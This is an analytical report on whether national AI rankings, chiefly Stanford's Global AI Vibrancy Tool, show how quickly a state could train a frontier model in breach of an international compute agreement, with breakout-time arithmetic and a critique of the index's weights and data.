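# National AI Power Rankings as Guides to How Fast a State Could Train a Frontier Model

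## What breakout capacity is and how a ranking is built

A national AI ranking orders countries by a single score for their activity in artificial intelligence. The publisher calculates this score, called a composite index, by combining dozens of figures for each country, such as the number of research papers, the amount of private investment and the number of supercomputers. Stanford University and the British news company Tortoise Media produce two of the best-known rankings for policymakers, companies and the general public.

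Anyone judging an agreement to limit AI needs narrower information about a state, namely its breakout time and breakout capacity. If several states promise to train no model beyond a certain size and one decides to break the promise, its breakout time is how long it needs, from the day of that decision, to train a model beyond the limit. Its breakout capacity is the chips, electric power, people, knowledge and money it could put into the effort, which together determine the breakout time. In most discussions the model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, though an agreement may well set its limit lower.

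### The nuclear original

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. A state that enriches uranium for power reactors can use the same centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium, and its breakout time is how long it would need to make enough for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits would have done so for at least ten years if Iran used only the enrichment plants it had declared.

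The Congressional Research Service notes that the deal does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time. The negotiators reached that figure indirectly, by capping the quantities that determine it. According to the Service, how fast a state can produce bomb material depends on its enrichment capacity and on the mass and enrichment level of the uranium it feeds into its centrifuges. So the deal restricted Iran's enrichment capacity and limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. An AI agreement could similarly cap chips instead of centrifuges.

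Two features of nuclear breakout times also apply to AI. First, a breakout time holds only for a given date and a given set of limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran exceeded its caps. The Congressional Research Service reports that by March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, and that in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". Second, a breakout time ends before the state has a weapon. *Appendix D*, the Arms Control Association's guide to breakout calculations, notes that it measures the time to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, and that the state would still have to design and build the explosive device. An AI breakout time likewise ends when the training run ends, before the state has tested or used the model.

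### Breakout time for AI

A September 2026 proposal on an online forum explicitly modeled a pause in AI development on the Iran deal. Its author argued that a pause should leave even a skilled and well-funded violator two to three years away from gravely dangerous AI, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human help or that enable attacks with biological weapons. The author wanted to be confident of one real year, long enough for slow institutions to react, and thought the estimates so uncertain that a nominal three years might turn out to be one. The author conceded that the choice of one year is somewhat arbitrary.

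The proposal also addressed a difference between AI and uranium. A capable AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. The closer the permitted models are to the dangerous level, the faster a violator can make the remaining progress. A pause can therefore lengthen breakout time by permitting fewer chips or only weaker models, and a stricter rule on one could offset a looser rule on the other. The starting points also differ, since the Iran deal bound a country that had no bomb, while large stocks of AI chips already exist and nobody monitors them well.

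A breakout time is long enough only if other states can detect a violation and respond before it runs out. One year is ample if they notice within a month, but too short if they need fourteen months. Iran seemed to meet this condition, since officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States expressed confidence that they would detect a breakout (Congressional Research Service, 2024). For AI, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, states this condition as an inequality: the delay before detection plus the time needed to respond must be shorter than the time the violator needs to catch up.

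The inequality gets harder to satisfy as a pause goes on. In Gan's worked example, two countries stop advancing their models, and the weaker one, six months behind, then resumes in secret. If it resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so catching up takes 8.6 months if the weaker country resumes after one year and 5.7 if it resumes after two. Inspectors who need ten months to notice a secret advance would therefore be too late if it began a year into the pause, though not if it began on the first day. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader, the 12 months would fall to 4.4. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and presented the example as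 a scenario, so these figures are not measurements of any actual country. But catch-up time would shrink under any agreement that lets chip stocks grow, because the cause is growth in computing power.

### A simple formula

For a single training run, a rough estimate of breakout time needs only one division:

breakout time = preparation time + training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

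Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The standard chip for these calculations is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

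Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements already use the same arithmetic. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) used it in reverse to find how many chips a violator would have to hide. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP within about two years, at 40% utilisation, would take roughly 20,000 H100s. Parshall assumed 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Other estimates assume 16-bit precision, at which the chip is half as fast.

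The illustrative runs below use round figures. Each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation, and preparation time is zero.

| Training compute | H100s | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | about 145 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | about 4 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | about 29 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | about 5 years |

In the top row, 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ operations take 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days. With a tenth as many chips, the same work takes ten times as long.

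A four-year run is hardly practical, though, because methods and hardware keep improving, and a rival run that started later with better ones would finish first. Parshall cites a rule from the research group Epoch AI that the longest run worth starting, in years, is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At present rates, that is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that suppressed most research and investment, the limit would be about two years, still only half the time the state with 10,000 chips needs. Such a state would do better to get more chips first, and its real breakout time would then depend on how quickly it could make, buy or smuggle them.

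Preparation time varies as much as training time does. A state whose companies already run a suitable data centre could switch the chips from serving customers to training and begin almost at once. A state that owns the chips but has nowhere to run them together would have to build a data centre first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre at 12 months. Adding four months to the 145 days gives a total of about nine months.

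### The target matters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the limit used in the lower half of the table. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. In the illustrative figures above, a state would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days with 1,000 H100s, or in seven hours with 100,000.

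MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, an estimate MIRI thinks is probably too low for recent progress. A cautious limit therefore has to be well below the current frontier. The limit is already below the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only around a million dollars. MIRI accepts that a low limit is harder to enforce, since 1,000 chips are far less noticeable than 100,000.

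So the same country can have a breakout time of hours, a month or several years, depending on the limit, and an estimate is of little use unless it states which limit it means. A short time to a low limit is also less alarming than it sounds. A state that has just passed 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the treaty, but with 2025 methods its new model would be weaker than many already in use.

Breakout time estimates also depend on assumptions about chip performance. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster its draft would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with five years in the table. MIRI's figure implies about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second from each chip, two and a half times the rate in the table. Two estimates can easily differ by that much even when they use the same facts about a country.

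### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits electric power, although the chips can't run without it. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need some 160 megawatts, as much as 135,000 average American households use. A state that had the chips but no spare grid capacity would have to wait for more capacity before it could use them. High power use also makes a facility harder to hide, because satellites can readily spot those above about 10 megawatts.

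Know-how is harder to measure. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a team whose methods are a year out of date needs three times the compute for the same result, and the 145 days become more than 14 months. How far behind a state is depends on what it can learn from others. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the weaker country's progress at first comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though this share is implied by the model and nobody has measured it. A state could also skip much of the training by stealing a finished model or starting from a published one. The formula would then overstate its breakout time, perhaps by a lot.

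The formula allows for only one training run, which succeeds. In practice, developers run many experiments before the final run, and large runs break down. A state that spends as much compute on trials as on the final model takes twice as long, though an experienced team wastes less. The need for experiments is also one reason more chips may help less than the formula suggests. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research, whereas in the formula four times the compute cuts training time to a quarter. The formula is probably the better guide for a state using a known recipe, but Gan's assumption looks more realistic for one that must still discover how to reach the frontier.

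### How a composite index is made

The makers of a national AI ranking start by choosing a wide range of indicators that might show how active a country is in AI. Each indicator is one measured quantity, such as the number of AI patents granted in a year. The makers usually group related indicators into pillars, such as research, economy or infrastructure. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Stanford's ranking, which at that time covered 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight pillars.

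Patents, dollars and internet speeds come in different units, so the makers must bring them to a common scale before they can add them. Stanford uses min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100 and places the others in proportion between them:

normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

So each score is relative to the other countries on the list. If the leading country doubles its investment and the others keep theirs the same, every country between the top and the bottom loses points.

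Some figures are always missing. Fattorini and colleagues impute each one, using the median of the other countries for that year. This keeps a country in the table but gives it a middling value that nobody has observed. A ranking's makers must also choose between measuring a country's total AI activity (scale) and its activity relative to population or economy (intensity). A small rich country can score very well on intensity with few chips.

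The next step is to weight the pillars and indicators. At Stanford, four senior team members each assigned weights according to how relevant they thought each pillar and indicator was, with less weight for pillars with limited data, and the team took the median. Other index makers weight everything equally or derive the weights statistically from how the indicators vary together. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the choice affects the result, and users of their online tool can set their own weights. Finally, a weighted average of the indicators gives each pillar's score, a weighted average of the pillar scores gives the country's score, and countries are ranked from the highest score to the lowest.

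In a weighted sum, a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another, which specialists call compensation. This is harmless for many purposes, and an index of general activity almost has to allow it, but it matters for breakout.

A hypothetical index gives equal weight to a country's AI chips, AI papers, AI degree programmes and AI laws passed. It scores each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the leader. The leader has a million H100-equivalents and 20 AI laws, and the lowest country has none of either. Country A has 100,000 H100-equivalents and scores 10 points for chips, while country B has 10,000 and scores 1, so A leads by 2.25 points after weighting. The two are level on papers and degree programmes, but B has two more AI laws than A, which are worth 2.5 points after weighting and put B above A. Yet A would need 145 days to complete a training run of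 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its own chips, and B would need four years.

The weights are only part of the problem. Min-max normalisation turned a tenfold difference in chips into nine points out of a hundred, because a much larger country stretched the scale. The breakout formula also multiplies its quantities, so a state with no chips has no breakout capacity, however many papers its universities publish. In an index, that state scores 0 on one indicator but can make up the points on others.

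A high rank may still go with a short breakout time. Countries with many chips tend to have many researchers and much investment too, so a ranking may track chip stocks even if none of its indicators counts chips well. Rankings also include measures meant to reflect talent and research experience, which the formula omits and a violator would certainly need. How well a particular index indicates breakout time depends on what it counts, how heavily it weights each indicator, and how closely its order of countries matches their actual stocks of chips.

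No published estimate of breakout time appears to have relied on a country ranking. Gan used forecasters' judgements about the gap between a leader and a follower, and Parshall used chip speeds and growth rates. Scher and colleagues write that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they cite Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests the models themselves.

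## Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The AI Index, a research project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), launched this ranking in 2017 and rebuilt it in November 2024. Fattorini and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in the paper that accompanied the new version. They define a country's AI vibrancy as the level of AI activity and development there, together with the technology's impact. This is much broader than breakout capacity, and they do not offer the score as a measure of how quickly a state could train a large model.

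Stanford HAI expects people to use the tool in arguments about which countries lead in AI. *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), which announced the new version, quotes the AI Index's project manager, Nestor Maslej, who hoped the tool would help policymakers and others ground "geopolitical AI narratives in fact". An official wondering which states could break an AI agreement might well start with this tool. In the ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06 out of 100, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. Singapore came tenth with 18.15.

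### How much each indicator counts

Each pillar has a weight from 0 to 10. The eight weights add up to 35, so a pillar's share of the total score is its weight divided by 35.

| Pillar | Indicators | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | 10 | 28.57% |
| Economy | 10 | 8 | 22.86% |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 6 | 17.14% |
| Policy and governance | 3 | 4 | 11.43% |
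| Responsible AI | 6 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Education | 2 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Public opinion | 3 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Diversity | 1 | 1 | 2.86% |

Some of the low weights reflect poor data. Education got a 2 partly because the figures cover only degree programmes taught in English. Infrastructure got a 6, although Fattorini and colleagues call it critical, because they had no figures on things like data centre availability. This is reasonable in a general ranking, where a heavy weight on bad data would distort the result. But it is a problem for someone interested in breakout, because computing hardware counts for less just because the team could not measure it well.

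Each indicator also has a weight from 0 to 10 within its pillar. Its share of the total score is therefore

share of total = pillar's share × (indicator's weight ÷ sum of the indicator weights in that pillar)

The four infrastructure indicators have weights of 10 (semiconductor exports), 9 (number of supercomputers), 10 (supercomputer performance) and 8 (internet speed), which add up to 37. The number of supercomputers thus makes up 9/37 of a pillar that is itself 17.14% of the total, which comes to 4.2%. The same calculation gives these shares for other indicators:

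| Indicator | Share of total |
|---|---|
| AI publications and citations (four indicators) | 11.8% |
| Supercomputer performance | 4.6% |
| Semiconductor exports | 4.6% |
| AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Number of supercomputers | 4.2% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI start-ups | 3.6% |
| Gender balance of AI talent | 2.9% |

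The two supercomputer indicators, the only ones that come close to counting chips, together make up 8.8% of the index's weight. No indicator measures electric power. Passing AI laws counts for about as much as supercomputer performance. The strategy indicator is yes or no, so a government that publishes a strategy document gains 4.4 points over one that does not, while the country with the most supercomputers gets 4.2 points for their number.

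Some of these shares are side effects of how the indicators are grouped into pillars. Gender balance is the only indicator in a small pillar, so it counts for more than twice as much as the number of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), which is one of 13 indicators in the biggest pillar.

The score also uses fewer than the nominal 42 indicators. Three have a weight of zero because too few countries have data. A fourth, semiconductor exports, had no data for any country in 2023. When that happens, Fattorini and colleagues drop the indicator and redistribute its weight among the others. If they did so within the infrastructure pillar, as their formula implies, the supercomputer indicators carried 12.1% of the weight in the 2023 ranking and internet speed carried 5.1%.

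### A score of 91 without a supercomputer

Suppose country C ranks first in the world on every indicator except the two for supercomputers, where it ranks last, and country D is the reverse. The published weights give C a score of 91.2 and D a score of 8.8. C's score is 21 points above the United States' actual score for 2023, and D's is less than half of Singapore's. The redistributed weights for 2023 give similar scores of 87.9 and 12.1.

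If the supercomputer indicators accurately measured a country's chips, C would have almost nothing to train a model on. D would have the machines but almost no research community or investment, so neither country could start immediately. D still seems better placed under an agreement that restricts chip sales, because it could easily obtain published methods and could hire foreign specialists, whereas C would have to smuggle its hardware or learn to make it.

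No real country resembles C or D. The more practical problem is that scores in the middle of the table are close together. Only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, about as many as the two supercomputer indicators are worth together. The United Arab Emirates finished fifth, 0.18 points ahead of France. If the legislature that passed the most AI laws that year passed ten, each law was worth 0.44 points, and one more French law would have put France ahead. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights, or a single unusual year, can substantially change the ranks of countries in the middle and lower tiers. They plan to add averages over three or five years.

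### People, money and experience

The indicators outside the infrastructure pillar have some relevance, since a violator would need researchers and money as well as chips. The most useful is probably the number of notable models, which are those Epoch AI lists as significant. A country whose developers produced several last year has people who know how to run large training jobs. But this indicator counts for only 3.7% of the total, and min-max normalisation compresses it further. China's 15 notable models in 2023, against 61 from the United States, gave it about 25 points out of 100 on this indicator, or 0.9 points of the final score. The indicator also records where the developers are, and they may have rented their chips in another country.

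The investment figures leave out most of the money that builds data centres. All four indicators of investment volume cover only funds that AI start-ups receive, through private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes or public offerings. They exclude what companies such as Microsoft and Google spend on data centres out of their own revenue. They also exclude government spending, although a state preparing to break an agreement would presumably pay for much of the work itself. Fattorini and colleagues list dedicated government budgets for AI among the data they would like to have.

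The tool measures talent mainly with LinkedIn data. The four LinkedIn indicators in the economy pillar are all rates, not headcounts: the share of members with AI skills or jobs, how common AI skills are compared with other countries, the growth of AI hiring relative to all hiring, and the net migration of AI talent per 10,000 members. These rates raise the scores of some small countries on Stanford's sub-index of economic competitiveness, which is built from the investment and talent indicators. Luxembourg, with well under a million inhabitants, scored 26.25 in 2023, just behind China's 27.09, even though this version of the ranking was not per person. A small country with a lively job market can therefore score very well and still lack enough engineers for one large training run.

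On a generous reading, 60% of the score is relevant to how soon a state could finish a training run. That counts all of the research and economy pillars, as evidence of know-how, people and money, plus the two supercomputer indicators. The other 40% covers matters such as public opinion, legislation, degree programmes and download speeds, which have little to do with how soon a run could be finished.

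### What the supercomputer figures measure

Both supercomputer indicators use the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest publicly known supercomputers that a group of researchers has published twice a year since 1993. The indicators are the number of listed machines in a country and those machines' combined Rmax, the speed each reached on a standard test called Linpack.

In the Linpack test, a machine solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Scientists who simulate the climate or nuclear explosions need that precision. AI developers generally train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and AI chips are much faster at those. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and about 990 trillion in 16-bit. Rmax therefore greatly understates how fast a machine built with AI chips can train a model, and by different amounts for different chips.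 The H100's successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast at 16-bit but slower at 64-bit. A country that replaced its H100s one for one with B200s would train models faster but could lose points in the ranking.

Someone who mistakes a supercomputer's Rmax for its training speed can greatly overestimate how long a training run would take. Microsoft's Eagle, third on the November 2023 list, had 14,400 H100s and an Rmax of 561 petaflops, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take three weeks, but Eagle could finish it in two days using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

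It is also unusual for a machine like Eagle to be on the list at all. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and to do so they have to take the whole machine away from other work, run the test and publish the result. A national laboratory welcomes the prestige, but a company that rents out its chips, or trains models on them, loses valuable machine time and shows its competitors how much hardware it has. The TOP500 therefore covers public research machines far better than commercial AI clusters. At Eagle's speed per chip, a single cluster of 100,000 H100s would have an Rmax of about 3.9 exaflops (3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), more than three times that of the American machine Frontier, which led the list in November 2023. Such a cluster would add nothing to its country's score if its owner did not enter it.

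China's newest large machines were missing for a different reason. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in high-performance computing, for a simulation on a new Sunway supercomputer that was still not on the list at the end of 2023. Specialists usually attribute its absence to American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres, since an entry would reveal which chips a centre had obtained. A state that planned to break an AI agreement would have the same motive to keep its hardware off a voluntary list.

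The number of machines is an even weaker measure, because each machine counts the same regardless of its speed. In November 2023, Frontier was nearly 600 times as fast as the machine in 500th place.

The TOP500 is of some use for judging breakout. Listed machines certainly exist, many contain the kinds of chip that can train AI models, and governments control a good number of them directly. Finland hosted LUMI, which ranked fifth in the world in November 2023 and has about 12,000 AMD graphics processors. It could pass a low limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP within days. The list therefore gives a minimum for a country's computing power, but it gives little information about the maximum, which matters more to anyone worried about a violation.

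### Chip exports and internet speed

Semiconductor exports have the same weight as supercomputer performance, but they seem to include no AI chips. Fattorini and colleagues take the figures from BACI, a world trade database, and describe the goods as parts of electrical apparatus, including diodes, transistors and photosensitive semiconductor devices. That wording closely follows heading 8541 of the Harmonized System, the worldwide customs classification, which covers simple components, solar cells and light-emitting diodes. Processors come under a separate heading for integrated circuits, 8542, and complete AI servers come under the headings for computers. The word "parts" in the indicator's name suggests an even narrower category, the subheading for components of the devices in 8541. The paper gives no customs code, so this match is based on the wording. If it is correct, a country could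 earn the indicator's 4.6 points by exporting parts for solar cells.

Even accurate figures on processor exports would be a doubtful guide to a country's breakout time. Chips sold abroad are no longer available to the country for training, although a large exporter could keep future production for itself. The quantity and quality of chips it could make in a year would be a better guide.

The internet speed indicator is a country's median download speed. This matters to people who use AI services over the internet, but chips in a training run exchange data through cables and switches inside the data centre. Fattorini and colleagues explain the United Arab Emirates' fifth place partly by its very fast internet, the only infrastructure strength they mention for it. They also present the tool as more specific to AI than rival indices, which is fair for most of the pillars, but none of the four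 infrastructure indicators is specific to AI.

### Missing countries and missing values

The tool's 36 countries do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, or Iran and North Korea, which feature heavily in discussions of nuclear violations. To qualify, a country normally needed data for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years. Fattorini and colleagues made exceptions for six strategically important countries (Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia, Mexico and Estonia) and advise caution about those countries' results.

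That caution applies most to Russia, which had no data for 19 of the 42 indicators in 2023. For nearly all of these, it received the median of the other countries. China lacked data for seven. Besides semiconductor exports, the most likely gaps are the five indicators that come from LinkedIn, which closed its last service in mainland China in 2023. If all five were missing, about a tenth of China's score depends on how common AI skills are among professionals in other countries.

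In 2023, 27 of the 36 countries had supercomputer data. The other nine probably had no machine on the TOP500, in which case the correct figure for each was zero. Median imputation instead gives them the value of the country ranked 14th among the 27, so a country with no listed supercomputer would score higher than 13 countries that had at least one.

This hardly affects the default ranking, because the United States is so far ahead that a middling country gets only a few points out of 100 on either indicator, which add less than one point to its total score. Countries that had released no foundation models may also have received the median for that indicator. Only 42% of countries had data on foundation models in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, probably because more countries had released them.

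### What the sliders can repair

Visitors to the tool's website can use sliders from 0 to 10 to change the default weights, which Stanford HAI describes as the team's own assessment. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, said in the 2024 announcement that no other national AI index allowed this, although the method paper's comparison of indices lists Tortoise's as customisable too. The team seems to have long been reluctant to settle on one set of weights. Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces what appears to be the introduction to an earlier version of the tool, which offered no single ranking on the grounds that such rankings are "notoriously tricky" and can be highly subjective.

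An analyst interested in breakout could use the sliders to remove irrelevant indicators. The table shows the scores for countries C and D after each of a series of cumulative changes to the published weights.

| Slider settings | Country C (no supercomputers) | Country D (only supercomputers) |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 91.2 | 8.8 |
| Exports and internet speed at 0 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Infrastructure pillar raised to 10 | 74.4 | 25.6 |
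| All other pillars at 0, except research and economy | 64.3 | 35.7 |
| Research and economy cut to 1 each | 16.7 | 83.3 |

The first three changes are easy to defend, but they still leave C far ahead. D overtakes it only when research and economy have almost no weight, at which point the index nearly duplicates the TOP500. This happens because every slider setting still adds up the indicators, so high scores on some can compensate for low scores on others.

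If a user kept only supercomputer performance, the imputed values would have their full effect on the ranking. Thirteen countries would come first, the next would tie with the nine that had no data, and the remaining 13 countries with supercomputers would rank below all of them. In the default ranking, the other indicators hide this error.

Stanford's Innovation Index, another of the tool's sub-indices, keeps only the research and infrastructure indicators, and is a sensible compromise for anyone who does not want to choose weights. If the two pillars keep their usual proportions, the supercomputer indicators make up 19% of the score, or 26% in 2023, which had no export data. The order at the top changes less than one might expect. The United States led in 2023 with 79.20, followed by China with 53.08 and then India, whose strengths in the tool are conference citations and software projects.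 Japan was a distant fourth with 16.96.

The tool's table view is more useful than any setting of the sliders because it shows the original figures for up to four countries at a time. An analyst can ignore the score and read how many notable models a country produced or what performance its listed supercomputers achieved. Stanford deserves credit for publishing these figures, which an analyst can at least try to use in an estimate of breakout time. But the tool covers only the quantities Stanford has collected, which do not include a count of AI chips or a figure for spare electricity.

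### The 2025 release

Stanford published a new version in November 2025, with data through 2024 and a "streamlined indicator set" (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). Press reports give more detail but disagree. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the team cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven, and merged the pillars on education, the workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar. Financial Express' *India ranks 3rd in Stanford Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) also gives seven pillars. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still gives 42 indicators in eight areas, which looks like a description of the previous version.

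The smaller set is more believable because it fits Stanford's own word, "streamlined". The exact figure of 23 is less certain, because an older version of the tool, which covered 29 countries, also had 23 indicators, and a reporter could have confused the two. None of these accounts gives the new weights, so the shares calculated above apply only to the 2024 version, and supercomputers may no longer carry 8.8%. With roughly half as many indicators, each remaining one probably counts for more, but the supercomputer indicators may have gained or lost weight depending on how the rest of their pillar changed.

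Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) promised another update of the tool by the end of 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. The team now has at least one kind of data it lacked two years earlier, since the report's online edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), maps the number of data centres in each country. Adding that number to the ranking would help only a little, because the infrastructure pillar's share of the total would stay the same. Under the 2024 weights, a new infrastructure indicator with the maximum weight of 10 would carry 3.6% of the total and reduce the supercomputer indicators' share from 8.8% to 6.9%. To give computing hardware a larger part in the score, Stanford would have to raise the weight of the whole pillar. It would also need to count chips or megawatts, since a count of buildings treats a small server hall the same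 as a site with 100,000 H100s.

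## India's rise to third place in the Stanford ranking

Stanford's November 2025 release, the first under the streamlined method, ranks countries for 2024. India came third with 21.59 points out of 100, ahead of South Korea with 17.24 and the United Kingdom with 16.64. The United States led with 78.60, and China was second with 36.95. The same release put India seventh for 2023, so Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported a climb of four places in one year.

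Newspapers and politicians soon treated the result as a measure of national power. The Hitavada's *India* (2025) called the country the world's third most competitive AI power. In January 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, placed India in a "second grouping" of AI powers. NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers* reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Stanford ranked India third for "AI preparedness". Stanford's tool is designed to score current vibrancy, not preparedness. According to ANI's *India Top AI-Ready Nation, Least Concentrated Equity Market* (2026), a J.P. Morgan report also placed India third in AI readiness, but far behind the United States and China in overall AI capabilities.

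India was 15 points behind China and 57 behind the United States. In the top ten listed by AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, India led fourth-placed South Korea by 4.35 points, while only 1.68 points separated South Korea from Canada in tenth. A small change in the data would therefore reshuffle the countries below India but probably leave India third, whereas a change of method could move India too.

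### Three ranks for the same year

Stanford has at different times ranked India fifth, fourth and seventh for 2023. The fifth place comes from an earlier version of the method paper, dated August 2024, which Stanford HAI still hosts online. By November 2024 India was fourth, behind the United Kingdom, which Stanford HAI's press release, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, placed third. A year later the team revised the 2023 ranking, moving India to seventh and the United Kingdom to sixth.

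| Version | Year ranked | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2023 | 5th (28.16) | 3rd (31.89) |
| November 2024 | 2023 | 4th (25.54) | 3rd (27.21) |
| November 2025 | 2023 | 7th | 6th |
| November 2025 | 2024 | 3rd (21.59) | 5th (16.64) |

The two November releases use different scoring methods, so differences between their scores do not measure progress or decline. India's headline score fell by four points between the releases while its rank improved. South Korea's score fell from 20.48 to 17.24, although it moved up from seventh to fourth. The United Kingdom's headline rank fell from third to fifth between the releases, but within the 2025 release it rose from sixth to fifth.

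India overtook the United Arab Emirates between August and November 2024, probably because the weights changed. Both versions of the ranking use the same 42 indicators and contain the same 2023 figures for private investment and notable models. Fattorini and colleagues set the August weights by relevance alone, but they also took data coverage into account for the November version. The United Arab Emirates' score fell by 6.2 points, while India's fell by 2.6.

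The 2025 change is harder to trace, because Fattorini and colleagues do not list the dropped indicators in their summary of that release. If AI Spectrum India and AffairsCloud are right that 23 indicators remain, the team removed at least 15 of the 38 that counted towards the original 2023 ranking. The new talent pillar also changed the weights of the remaining education, workforce and diversity indicators.

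Removing just one of India's best indicators could have lowered its rank by one place. India ranked first for citations of AI conference papers in 2023, which gave it 2.9 points under the November 2024 weights, more than its 2.8-point lead over the United Arab Emirates, then fifth. The new set of indicators and pillars is therefore the most likely cause of India's fall to seventh, though Stanford may also have corrected some of the 2023 data.

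India's rise from seventh to third is better evidence of a real change, because both ranks come from the same release. But the rise covers only one year, and one unusual value could have caused it.

### What India scores well on

The 2024 method paper gives the fullest account of India's strengths. The table shows the maximum each indicator could add to a country's score under the weights used then, which may differ from the 2025 weights.

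| Indicator | India in 2023 | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| AI journal publications | 3rd | 3.3 |
| AI conference citations | 1st | 2.9 |
| AI projects on GitHub | 2nd | 2.9 |
| Growth of AI hiring relative to all hiring | up 16.8% | 2.2 |
| Share of social media discussion of AI | 2nd | 2.0 |
| Number of social media posts about AI | 2nd | 1.5 |

Publications and citations would do little to shorten a training run. They show that a country has researchers who can follow the field, and a state without such researchers would need longer to prepare. But published research is open to every state, and most of the AI conference papers covered by the citation indicator have nothing to do with training large models. Knowledge of how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months is scarce, and the companies that have it publish only part of it.

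Much the same applies to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A student's coursework and a widely used training library each count as one project. India's second place reflects its very large number of programmers, some of whom could help prepare a training run, but anyone in the world can download the public code.

The hiring figure is a growth rate, and it would still be 16.8% if AI hiring stayed flat and all other hiring fell by about 14%. Real growth in AI hiring could shorten preparation by a few weeks or months if the recruits had trained large models before, but the indicator counts such recruits together with people who add chatbots to company websites. The figure is for 2023, the year for which the 2025 release ranks India seventh, so it cannot explain India's later climb to third place, although Republic World (2025) used it that way.

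India also does well on AI skill penetration, LinkedIn's measure of how common AI skills are, which could add at most 1.1 points in 2024. It is somewhat more relevant than hiring growth because it measures skills people already have, but LinkedIn members in India are probably a small and unusually technical part of the workforce. Social media volume is irrelevant to training time.

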